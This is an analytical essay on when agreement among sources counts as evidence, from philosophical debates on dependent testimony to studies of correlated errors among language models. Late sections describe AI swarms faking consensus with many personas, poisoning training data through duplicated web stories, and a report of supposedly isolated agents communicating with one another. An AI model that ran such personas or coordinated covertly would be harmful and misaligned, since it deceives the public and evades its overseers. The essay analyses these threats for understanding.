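The first bracket is the value of the guru's word, and the second is what the follower adds. A blind follower always agrees with the guru, whether or not the guru is right, so the second bracket is 1/1 and the follower adds nothing. A follower who agrees only 80% of the time also adds nothing if that figure is the same when the guru is right as when the guru is wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

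A follower's agreement with a guru adds evidence only if the follower is more likely to agree when the guru is right than when the guru is wrong. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The follower may have reached the opinion independently, such as by running a different experiment. Or the follower may have listened to the guru's reasons, looked for objections the guru had missed, and found that none succeeded.

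Goldman notes that if people's opinions deserve some credence by default, then the number of people who agree would seem to matter a great deal. John Pollock suggested to him that hearers may also presume that experts' opinions are independent of one another, unless they have evidence otherwise. Goldman rejects this because people who work in the same field are so often influenced by the same third party. His objection is at least as strong for a forum, where everyone can read the earlier posts before writing their own.

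### Followers who choose whom to follow

David Coady (not the C. A. J. Coady who wrote *Testimony*) argues in *When experts disagree* (2007) that Goldman's principle does not always hold. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, illustrate his objection with a weather forecaster. Suppose sensible people who know the forecaster's record all repeat the forecast. They may be poor meteorologists but good judges of meteorologists. If so, their agreement is evidence that the forecaster is worth believing.

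Jennifer Lackey makes a related objection in a chapter of *The Epistemology of Disagreement* (2013). She distinguishes autonomous dependence, in which people assess a source and stay alert for reasons to doubt it, from non-autonomous dependence, in which they merely parrot it. She agrees that parroting adds nothing. But someone who relies on a source autonomously has at least judged it reliable, and Lackey thinks this gives their opinion some weight of its own, even if it rests entirely on that source.

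Suppose a woman posts that the water is unsafe. She is equally likely to be a careful tester, who is right 90% of the time, or a guesser, who is right 50% of the time. Her post therefore has the usual ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. One such follower, a friend who knows her habits, shares her post with probability 0.8 if she is careful and 0.2 if she guesses. The friend knows nothing about water, but sharing the post raises the ratio to about 4.6, compared with 5.4 for a second independent poster. More friends who judge her separately would raise it further, but never above 9, the ratio for somebody the resident knows to be careful.

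This agrees with Goldman's formula. If the water is safe, a woman who calls it unsafe is more likely to be a guesser, and her friend is less likely to share what she wrote. So from the resident's point of view, the friend discriminates between true and false posts. An account that shares everything, as a bot might, would leave the ratio at 2.3.

### Could you have predicted the agreement?

Barnett defends the view that completely dependent opinions add nothing, and gives an account of complete dependence. In his main example, you are cheating in a logic exam by looking at the answers of three classmates who are about equally good at logic. Anna has given one answer, and Beth and Chad have given the opposite one. Siding with the majority seems sensible until you remember seeing Chad copy from Beth.

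On Barnett's account, Chad's opinion is completely dependent on Beth's if a hearer who knows how they work could have predicted with certainty what Chad would write from what Beth wrote. Their agreement is then worth no more as evidence than Beth's answer alone. Whether two opinions are dependent therefore varies with what the hearer knows.

Barnett uses this test to answer Lackey. Suppose Chad copies Beth's answers but checks them, and has a 50% chance of correcting any mistake. You could not have been certain that he would agree with Beth, so his agreement counts as extra evidence. If Beth is right five times in six, and Chad never changes a correct answer, their agreement raises the probability that she is right from 83% to 91%. Agreement from an equally good classmate who worked independently would raise it to 96%.

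Now suppose Chad doesn't check the answer, but copies Beth only if he considers her reliable. If you don't know what he thinks of her, his agreement shows that he trusts her, which is some evidence in her favour. If you already know that he trusts her, you can predict that he will copy her, so seeing him do it gives you no further evidence. Barnett observes that Chad's good opinion of Beth would be just as useful to you if he were ill on the day of the exam and copied nothing.

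This reply accepts most of what David Coady and Lackey wanted to protect. On all three views, vetting a source produces evidence. They differ over whether someone who vets a source and then relies on it entirely should be called completely dependent.

Barnett's other main example is harder for Lackey to explain. In it, people can tell a chick's sex either by how it moves its head or by how it struts. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. Dawn uses one method and judges a chick to be female, while millions of people use the other and judge it to be male. Barnett says you should think the two possibilities equally likely, since you have learned only that the methods disagree. Without Dawn's judgment, you should be 90% confident that the chick is male, whether one person or a million had used the other method.

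The millions add nothing because they would all be wrong about the same chickens, even if they have never met. Lackey can explain why parrots add nothing by pointing out that they form their beliefs irrationally, but that explanation doesn't apply here, since these people are all rational and have all examined the chicken themselves. Similarly, ten neighbours who each test their own tap may all use the same brand of kit. If that kit reads some harmless mineral as lead, their ten tests provide little more evidence than one would.

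Barnett himself shows that his test misses some worthless opinions. Suppose Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite. You can't predict his answer with certainty, and he will be right more often than not, yet he tells you nothing that Beth hasn't already told you. Goldman's formula handles this case because Chad agrees with Beth five times in six whether she is right or wrong. Goldman's condition is therefore more general than Barnett's. It also shows why an operator can't turn copied posts into evidence by making a few of them disagree at random.

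Dependence between speakers can even make their agreement stronger evidence. Barnett imagines that Beth and Chad are contrarians who are each right five times in six but disagree as often as that accuracy allows. They are both right two-thirds of the time and disagree the rest, so any answer they agree on must be correct. Something similar can happen with people who have complementary skills. If the water company's most loyal defender and its most persistent critic both say that the water is unsafe, the resident has better evidence than two independent posters of the same reliability would provide.

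### Ten posts and a 1% doubt

The ratio of 4,784 depends on complete independence. Suppose there is a 1% chance, unrelated to whether the water is safe, that all the posts repeat one common source. This source is as reliable as any single poster, so it calls the water unsafe with probability 0.7 if it is unsafe and 0.3 if it is safe. For *n* unanimous posts, the ratio becomes

(0.99 × 0.7ⁿ + 0.01 × 0.7) / (0.99 × 0.3ⁿ + 0.01 × 0.3).

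For ten posts, this is about 11.6. The small chance of a common source has removed more than 99% of the original ratio.

Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance that an operator would make all the accounts call the water unsafe regardless of the truth. The ratio is then

(0.99 × 0.7ⁿ + 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.3ⁿ + 0.01),

which is about 3.8 for ten posts. The table shows how each ratio changes as the number of unanimous posts grows.

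| Unanimous posts | All independent | 1% chance of a common source | 1% chance of an operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 12.7 | 11.7 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 69 | 32.1 | 14.2 |
| 6 | 161 | 33.2 | 11.8 |
| 8 | 879 | 20.9 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 4,784 | 11.6 | 3.8 |

If the posts may share a common source, the ratio peaks at six posts and then falls, so ten unanimous posts are about as strong evidence as three. If an operator may be involved, it peaks at five. In either case, a seventh post makes the resident less confident that the water is unsafe, even though it is another report that the water is unsafe.

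This is because each further post makes independent agreement less likely, while a common source produces ten matching posts as easily as two. If the water is safe, ten independent posters would almost never all call it unsafe, so when ten posts do, they nearly always have a common source. As the number of posts grows, the resident should become more convinced that there is only one source, and the ratio falls towards 2.3, the value for a single source. In the operator's case it falls towards 1, which would mean the posts are no evidence.

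We can express the loss as an effective number of speakers, the number of independent speakers who would provide as much information as the group. Ten posts are equivalent to about 2.9 independent speakers if there is a 1% chance of a common source, and to about 1.6 if there is a 1% chance of an operator.

If a resident starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that the water is unsafe, ten independent posts would raise that to 98%, but ten posts with a possible common source would raise it to only about 11%, and ten with a possible operator to about 4%. The posts would remain convincing only if a shared origin were much less likely. If the chance of a common source were one in 10,000, the ratio for ten posts would be about 790. The resident would therefore learn more by finding out how the posts came about than by reading another ten.

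A dissenting post can strengthen the evidence that the water is unsafe. Suppose nine posts call the water unsafe and one calls it safe. If a common source would have made all ten agree, the dissent rules it out, and the ratio rises from 11.6 to about 879. This assumes that a common source controls either every post or none. If there is a 1% chance that the nine share a source while the dissenter is independent, the ratio is only about 6.7. An operator who understood that dissent can make the other posts look independent would have one account disagree.

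The calculation also assumes that all ten people would have posted whether or not they were worried. If only worried residents post about the water, ten worried posts are weaker evidence than calculated.

### Too good to be true

In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) found the same effect in other settings. In one example, archaeologists use a test that is wrong 30% of the time to determine whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy. In 1% of pots, contamination makes the test point to Britain nine times out of ten, wherever the pot was made. Confidence in a British origin peaks after five tests that all point to Britain, then falls towards 50% as more tests agree.

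They then apply the model to police line-ups. Using earlier experiments, they estimate that a witness picks out the suspect 52% of the time if the suspect is guilty and 13% of the time if not. In a biased line-up, such as one where the suspect stands out, witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time either way. If 1% of line-ups are biased, and guilt and innocence were equally likely to begin with, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% certain. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

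Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule of ancient Jewish law, under which the Sanhedrin, a court, acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to condemn. They think the rule has a sound statistical basis, though they acknowledge that judges who confer are not independent.

The statistician Andrew Gelman responded in a blog post, also called *Too good to be true*, that their conclusions were mostly reasonable but exaggerated. He could not believe a news report's statement that the witnesses' chance of being right falls to that of a random guess, and he suspected that the result depended heavily on an independence assumption. The fall does depend on strong assumptions, namely that the bias affects every witness and makes them pick an innocent suspect as readily as a guilty one. Gunn and colleagues say that police might in practice run the procedure properly for some witnesses and not for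 others. They also show that if a contaminated test keeps some of its accuracy, confidence falls at first but eventually recovers as more results come in.

The assumptions are more realistic for a forum that an operator has targeted. One person can control all ten accounts and choose what they claim without looking at any water tests. The resident can't know that the chance of this is exactly 1%, but it would be hard to argue for a much lower figure on an open forum, where anyone can buy accounts for a few cents.

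### Repetition from a source of unknown reliability

Independence usually makes evidence stronger, but the resident should not always prefer reports from two sources to two reports from one. Pilditch and colleagues describe an exception that Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann identified in 2003. When we do not know whether a source is reliable, a repeated result can show that the source isn't just producing noise.

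Suppose the resident has some cheap water-testing kits. Each kit has a 20% chance of working perfectly. Otherwise, it gives random results, reporting contamination a quarter of the time. If two different kits each report contamination, the likelihood ratio is 4. If the same kit reports it twice, the ratio is 5, because a broken kit would do that only one time in sixteen. The repeated result is therefore good evidence that the kit works and that its reports are correct.

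The advantage of using the same kit twice disappears when the kits are more likely to work. If each has a 50% chance of working, two results from different kits give a ratio of 25, compared with 17 for two results from the same kit. The resident has less to learn about whether the kit works and gains more from a separate check.

For this reason, asking a chatbot the same question several times in separate conversations can be useful. If its answers vary, as Full Fact found chatbots' answers can, the resident learns that any single answer could be partly due to chance. If they stay the same, chance becomes a less likely explanation. But the exception applies only to sources whose errors are random. Repetition can't distinguish a reliable source from a chatbot that has learned an outdated fact and repeats it consistently, or from an operator's accounts, which will agree however often the resident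 asks.

### Reports that pass through other people

Researchers often calculate the effects of dependence with Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows show how facts and reports influence one another. Each report has a table giving its probability for every combination of the things that influence it. Pilditch and colleagues argue that these networks fail in some ordinary social exchanges.

In an example from Pilditch and colleagues, Alex and Jessie both tell Danny about the weather, and you hear only from Danny. It still seems to matter whether Alex and Jessie saw the same forecast. To include Danny in a Bayesian network, you must specify how likely he is to predict a storm given what the other two told him. Pilditch and colleagues suppose that he predicts a storm 70% of the time if both of them did, 50% if only one did, and 30% if neither did. With these numbers, the network gives Danny's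 report the same value whether Alex and Jessie saw the same forecast or different ones.

That result is partly due to the numbers. Danny's probability rises by the same 20 percentage points for each friend who predicts a storm, so it makes no difference how often the two agree. If Danny predicted a storm only when both friends did, the network would give his report a higher value when they had used separate forecasts. But the broader point still holds, because the table describes how Danny responds to his friends, not how he should. If he would give less weight to friends who had seen the same forecast, somebody has to work out how much less and enter it by hand, even though the network was supposed to calculate that amount.

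Bayesian networks are also hard to apply in practice. Standard ones do not allow loops, but people on a forum reply to one another and change their minds. The calculations quickly become unmanageable as more people join in. The resident seldom knows who has been talking to whom. A poster who writes "everyone I've spoken to says the water is bad" may have spoken to some of the other nine posters, or to people who had read their posts. The resident could still make a rough allowance for this, as in the calculation with a 1% doubt, but no formula gives its correct size.

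### Whether people discount dependent reports

People seem to know that independent sources are better, but they don't always reason accordingly. In *Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies*, Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch (2025) analysed responses from 465 people who were asked to imagine investigating a warehouse fire for an insurance company. They all began with roughly even odds of arson, then read a report by Eric, an experienced fire investigator, who concluded that it was arson.

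Two more investigators were available. Robert had seen Eric's report before writing his own, and Jimmy had not. The researchers varied whether these two worked for Eric's company, whether they examined the same evidence as Eric, and whether they agreed with him. Participants first chose whose report they would rather see, or said the two would be equally valuable. They then read Robert's report and estimated the probability of arson. Finally, they read Jimmy's and estimated the probability again, imagining they had not seen Robert's.

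Most participants preferred Jimmy, the independent investigator. The preference was stronger when the investigators worked for the same company as Eric and had examined the same evidence. When the investigators came from different companies and had examined different evidence, participants were more likely to consider the two reports equally valuable. This is reasonable, because an investigator who has inspected the gas pipes can add something new even after reading a colleague's report about an oily rag.

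But when the reports arrived, participants changed their estimates by about as much for Robert as for Jimmy. The change depended heavily on whether the new report agreed with Eric's, and there was no sign that shared evidence or a shared employer affected it. Madsen and colleagues cite earlier work that found a similar gap between recognising dependence and allowing for it.

The design may have hidden some of the effect. Participants had to disregard Robert's report when they judged Jimmy's, which is difficult. Few of them had probably ever investigated a fire, and the researchers suggest that people might do better with something familiar, such as workplace gossip. The experiment involved only two reports at a time, so it does not show how people would respond to ten.

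Other experiments suggest that people's mistakes vary with the type of dependence between sources. According to Pilditch and colleagues, people tend to overlook the redundancy when sources share evidence, but seem to judge the effect of a shared background more accurately. People also fail to notice when a dependent source is more informative than an independent one.

The forum makes this even harder because the resident, unlike the participants in the experiment, isn't told who has seen what. Ten posts appear under ten names, and nothing on the page shows that nine of them came from the same leaflet. Even if a moderator pointed this out, the resident might agree that a neighbour's separate test would be better evidence than another repetition of the leaflet, yet still give the two almost equal weight.

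## How far AI speakers are correlated or coordinated

Suppose the resident gives up on the forum and asks three chatbots from competing companies about the tap water, and all three say it is safe. The chatbots may have learned from much the same text, so they could all be wrong for the same reason even though nobody arranged their agreement. The ten forum posts raise a different worry, since one operator may have used AI to write them all. Accidental agreement is easier to study than coordination because researchers can ask hundreds of models thousands of questions and compare the answers, while operators hide what they do.

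### Giving the same wrong answer

Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so to test for shared mistakes, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models on questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs drawn from 71 models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random guessing among the three wrong options would have produced 33%. On another set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing.

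Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people who had never met would also tend to choose the tempting ones. Part of the excess agreement therefore comes from the questions rather than from anything the models have in common.

On the larger set of models, having the same developer raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by about seven percentage points, and having the same architecture raised it by about eight. Accurate models shared more mistakes than inaccurate ones, even when different companies had built them on different architectures. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

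Shared mistakes also distort tests in which one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that the grader overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer.

### How many independent speakers a group is worth

If models share mistakes, nine of them provide less evidence than nine independent speakers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) estimated how much less, using nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct.

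Two models' errors are correlated if the models tend to go wrong on the same pairs of sentences. A correlation of 1 means that they go wrong on exactly the same pairs, and 0 means that there is no such tendency. The average among the nine models was 0.39. To convert this into an effective number of speakers, Kohli used a formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

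where *k* is the number of speakers and *r* is the average correlation between their errors.

The formula comes from asking how much averaging people's opinions helps. When *k* speakers are independent, their errors partly cancel out, and the variance of their average error is 1/*k* of the variance of one speaker's error. When their errors are correlated, less cancels out, and the variance is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* of a single speaker's. The effective number is the number of independent speakers whose average would vary by the same amount. It falls from *k* when *r* is 0 to one when *r* is 1. Kohli's nine models are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent speakers. Adding more models of the same kind would barely help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, which here is about 2.6.

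The majority verdict of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli calculated that nine independent models with the same individual strengths and weaknesses would have reached about 94%. The difficulty of the sentence pairs, measured by how much people had disagreed about each one, explained only about 7% of the shortfall. Rewording the instructions hardly changed the effective number, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.9.

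All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and these unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time. When at least one model disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. Unanimity was therefore evidence that a verdict was right, but much weaker evidence than it would have been if the models were independent. Unanimous verdicts from independent models would have been right about 99.98% of the time.

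### When every model fails at once

Kish's formula describes how a group does on average, so it can overstate how reliable unanimous agreement is. In the earlier calculation with a 1% chance of a common source, the correlation between any two posters is 0.01, and the formula gives 9.2 effective speakers. But ten unanimous posts were worth only about 2.9 independent ones. The common source is too rare to affect the average much, even though it accounts for nearly all unanimous mistakes.

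Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a similar gap among 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), all 67 models failed, while a standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of language models predicted 2.1%. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 17 such problems, and Chen estimates that joint failures were between 1.7 and 3.4 times as common as predicted. Joint failure also doesn't imply agreement, since 67 models could in principle give 67 different wrong answers.

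*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 models in an earlier comparison had answered incorrectly. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong option, and on six others 36 of them did. In some of these cases the models agreed because the question or its official answer was flawed. When many good models agree on an answer that the key marks wrong, the key is worth checking.

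### Whether people are more independent

Kohli puts human annotators at 4.0 to 5.8 effective speakers, roughly twice the models' 2.2 to 2.5 on the same three sets of questions. For each question, Kohli drew ten labels from the pool of 100 and treated them as the answers of ten interchangeable annotators, rather than following the same ten people across questions. The result therefore describes an average pair of annotators, and two neighbours with the same schooling and newspaper could be much more alike. The comparison also uses ten human labels but only nine models. Applying the formula to nine people with the same correlations lowers the human range slightly, to about 3.9 to 5.5.

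A more serious problem is that Kohli used the same annotators to decide the right answers. If most people misread a sentence in the same way, their misreading counted as correct, and any models that read it properly counted as wrong. The method therefore hides the mistakes that most people share, which are the ones that would make people look correlated. The true gap between people and models may be smaller than it appears in Kohli's figures.

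*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a larger gap for forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which Spiro contrasts with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. But the human range comes from another study, which did not use the same questions. Some of the 0.77 also reflects how unpredictable the events were, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0). Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if nobody could have predicted the events any better.

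*Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) compared how AI models and people diagnosed school pupils' mistakes in mathematics tutoring sessions. Three models agreed with one another considerably more than two human raters did before discussing their differences. But the models' diagnoses differed systematically from those the humans settled on. Someone who saw only the models' agreement would have overestimated how reliable the models were.

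Together, these results make it likely that models from different companies resemble one another more than randomly chosen people do, but they do not show how much more.

### Newer models and different companies

Chen's figures show no clear increase in correlation as models improve, though Kim and colleagues' finding that accurate models share more mistakes suggests there might be one. In Chen's group of 15 models, which included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average correlation was 0.46 on a mixture of easier questions and 0.38 on harder ones, which is close to Kohli's 0.39 for older models. Chen and Kohli used different questions, so a moderate change in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

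Recent models still share mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (October 2026) put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4%. A few of the questions were unfair, for example because they depended on a document the models did not have. The strongest models gave the most similar answers regardless of developer, and Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to Gemini's than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

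It might seem that the resident could avoid shared mistakes by choosing chatbots from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, published in November, give a formula that shows why this may achieve little. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the probabilities that each of two models accepts a false claim, and *r* the correlation between their errors. The probability that both accept it is

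*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose two models each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors were independent, they would both accept 1% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36 they both accept 4.2%, and with a correlation of 0.26 they both accept 3.3%. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but each model's error rate falls to 5%, they both accept 2.0%. In this example, halving the error rates helps more than reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26.

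The two correlations come from one of Gorbett and colleagues' own tests, in which simple classifiers judged claims from the internal activity of 15 openly available models. The correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%, and there was no improvement with another type of classifier. None of the 15 was among the newest commercial models, so Chen and Manrique and colleagues provide better evidence about those.

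How models behave may be a better guide to their independence than who made them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measured how differently 38 models wrote by testing how well a file-compression program could shrink their answers together. Models that wrote differently shared somewhat fewer wrong answers on unrelated tests. When groups of five models answered by majority vote, groups chosen for their differences gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. In *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026), three models chosen because they reasoned differently made better forecasts than a vote of all 25 models. An ordinary user can't easily run such tests, and knowing which company made a model is a poor substitute.

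### One model under ten names

An operator can use one model to write ten posts in different styles. Even if the operator lets the model decide what is true, the posts may be nearly as dependent on one another as copies.

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured how strongly errors are correlated within and between models. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 small, openly available models to questions asking for a rough estimate of a quantity. Errors in answers from the same model had a correlation of about 0.91, so thirty answers from one model were equivalent to about 1.1 independent answers. Between different models the correlation was 0.59, and thirty answers were equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones.

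The repeated answers varied around the same mistaken value. Averaging thirty answers removed the variation but not the mistake, so the typical error fell by only 1.7%. Letting copies of a model discuss a question for three rounds cut their disagreement by 93% but left the shared mistake unchanged. A reader who watched ten accounts argue and then agree could easily take their agreement as a sign that they had found the truth.

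Kish's formula makes it possible to compare these correlations for a group of ten speakers:

| Speakers | Correlation of errors | Ten are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators (Kohli) | 0.08–0.16 | 4.0–5.8 |
| Different models judging sentences (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Different models on mixed questions (Chen) | 0.46 | 1.9 |
| Different small models estimating quantities (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.59 | 1.6 |
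| One small model estimating quantities ten times (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.91 | 1.1 |

The tasks differ, so the table gives only a rough ranking. The human correlations are the ones that Kohli's effective numbers imply.

### Why models share mistakes

Spiro suggests that models from different companies fail alike because they learn from overlapping parts of the public internet, developers adjust them to please human raters in similar ways, and most have a similar basic design. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) cites work that adds shared prompts as another cause. Researchers do not yet know how much each factor contributes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of AI judge made mistakes in the same places. Its data fitted several explanations equally well, including shared training, overly literal reading and disagreement among the human raters.

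Models may also have inherited mistakes from people. Spiro compared how far models and human forecasters overestimated or underestimated the chance of "yes" in five subject areas. Among questions settled before ChatGPT's release, the human and model patterns had a correlation of 0.87, so people were making similar mistakes before they could have copied them from a chatbot. This is weak evidence because it covers only five subject areas, but it is what we would expect if models learn from human writing.

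When chatbots agree about one town's water, the cause may simply be that there is only one web page on the subject. If that page is out of date, every chatbot that relies on it will give the same outdated answer, however different the chatbots are otherwise.

Chatbots can also make people more alike. If ten real neighbours each ask the same chatbot and post its answer, they are all honest speakers, but they share a source. *Unanimously Bullish* cites a study of stock trading which found that, after ChatGPT's release, trading in companies that are hard to assess became more one-sided, as would happen if many investors relied on the same models. Spiro looked for a similar effect on 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the release. People's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but no more than we would expect if people were learning what was going to happen.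 Spiro's study had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also collectively more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them, whereas a resident who knows nothing about nitrate has more reason to rely on a chatbot.

### AI swarms and synthetic consensus

In the cases discussed so far, nobody was trying to make the speakers agree. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues consider what happens when somebody does in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, January 2026). They define a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt to people's reactions as they go, need little human supervision, and can work on several platforms at once.

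Older networks of fake accounts mostly repeated the same messages on a schedule, which made them easier to catch because detectors look for accounts that behave too similarly for it to be a coincidence. In an AI swarm, one account on the town forum could pose as a worried father who complains about the taste of the water, and another as a retired plumber who mentions old pipes. A third could defend the water company for a week and then turn against it. The resident would see what looked like different people with different reasons, although one operator had chosen the conclusion in advance.

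Schroeder and colleagues call the result synthetic consensus, an appearance of wide agreement that coordinated accounts create. It misleads people because they treat posts and likes as signs of what others think, which makes it a form of the fake higher-order evidence Harris described. Likes may also lead the platform to show a post to more people. Schroeder and colleagues expect that as AI posts fill people's feeds, readers and ranking systems will rely more on verification badges, existing fame and follower counts, although operators can fake follower counts too.

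These signals can also support one another. If the resident doubts the plumber's post, its forty likes may reassure them, and if they doubt the likes, they may find that some came from accounts with hundreds of followers. But one operator may control all of these accounts, in which case the checks add no independent evidence, even though they seem to. Real people who find the claim convincing then repeat it, so some of the agreement becomes genuine, though it is still based on what the operator said.

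Kish's formula understates this problem. It counts perfectly correlated speakers as one effective speaker, but a thousand accounts whose operator ignores the tests are equivalent to zero speakers, as in the earlier calculation.

Much of what Schroeder and colleagues describe is a projection, as they acknowledge. They call the harms conditional because they depend on how platforms rank posts, what advertisers pay for and how well moderators work. When they say that one person could run thousands of personas, or that a swarm could run millions of small experiments to find the most persuasive wording, they are describing what the technology makes possible. The documented cases they mention are less dramatic, and none requires a swarm with all five properties. Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and invented news outlets have influenced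 public debates. Language models have also changed people's deeply held beliefs in laboratory experiments.

AI agents may sometimes coordinate without anyone telling them to. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR found that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another.

### Stories written for machines

An operator can also try to influence other people's chatbots. Schroeder and colleagues describe "LLM grooming", which means filling the web with false stories so that developers' programs collect them as training data. Their example is the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of web domains. Its sites are awkward to use and get few visitors, so Schroeder and colleagues conclude that they are aimed mainly at the programs that collect text for language models.

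The existence of the sites is well documented, but their purpose is inferred from how they look and who visits them. The inference is plausible, since it makes little sense to publish the same article hundreds of times for readers who never come. Schroeder and colleagues describe invented stories becoming fixed in a model when its developer next trains it, but the features of the sites do not show how often this has happened. Developers also filter their training data, and hundreds of identical copies of a story are easier to filter out than hundreds of rewritten versions.

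If the method works, the operator could exploit accidental correlation between AI models. Competing companies collect text from the same web, so a story planted there could reach several of their models. A resident who distrusted the forum and asked three chatbots instead might get the operator's story from all three. The chatbots would be honest in the sense that nobody had instructed them to mislead, and each company could truthfully deny any connection with the operator.

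A subject that few people write about is probably easier to influence in this way. An operator would have to outweigh thousands of sources on whether lead is poisonous, but a dozen invented articles could outnumber the genuine ones on whether a particular town's water is safe.

### What influence campaigns have achieved

Russia's Internet Research Agency used people, not AI, to run the best-known influence campaign, on Twitter in 2016. The campaign had less effect than many people assume. Schroeder and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content and detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

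Schroeder and colleagues warn against calling the campaign a complete failure, since the agency also wanted to spread uncertainty and distrust, which a study of opinions and turnout might not reveal. They think the result illustrates the limits of human labour. People are expensive and slow and can try only a few approaches, whereas an AI system can work around the clock and learn from every response.

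This argument is convincing if the campaign failed because it produced too little material or never found the right message, but less so if it failed because most of its posts reached a small group who follow such accounts anyway. In that case, more posts would mainly give that group more to read. A swarm would do better only if it could win acceptance in communities that the Russian accounts never reached. Schroeder and colleagues think it could, because agents can map a social network, pick out receptive groups and adopt their slang. The 2016 figures can't confirm or refute this prediction.

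The resident's forum differs from Twitter in ways that might help an operator. Nearly everyone who cares about the water may read the same discussion, so ten accounts could reach most of them. Few residents have a settled opinion about nitrate, and some will hear about it only on the forum, whereas voters in a presidential election usually have firm loyalties and hear about the candidates from many sources. But claims about nitrate can be tested in a laboratory, unlike claims about which candidate deserves to win. The water company can publish its test results, and a neighbour can have a sample tested.

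Evidence from other settings only partly shows whether AI swarms change what people believe. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models can change political opinions in conversation, but their participants were in an experiment and talked to one model at a time. Researchers have bought fake accounts for a few cents each, which shows that engagement is cheap but not that it persuades anyone. A direct test would have to compare beliefs in communities that a swarm has entered with beliefs in similar communities that it has not. Researchers could hardly run such an experiment without deceiving people, and a competent operator would try to hide which communities its swarm had entered.

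### What agreement is still worth

People are correlated too, because they read the same newspapers, learn from the same textbooks and repeat one another's rumours. We don't conclude from this that human agreement is worthless. Agreement among correlated speakers can still be good evidence if the speakers are accurate.

Suppose two chatbots each accept 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. If one chatbot accepts a claim, the likelihood ratio is 9. If both accept it and their errors are independent, the ratio is 81. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, the ratio is about 18. The second chatbot then doubles the strength of the evidence instead of multiplying it by nine, though asking it may still be worthwhile.

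How far agreement supports an answer depends heavily on how accurate the model is on that kind of question. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) put each of a set of medical questions to one small model eight times. Its unanimous answers were wrong 13.4% of the time on questions in the style of a medical licensing exam and 79.0% of the time on expert-level questions. The agreement looked the same in both cases, so the resident would need to know which kind of question they were asking. A question about this month's water in one small town may well be hard for chatbots.

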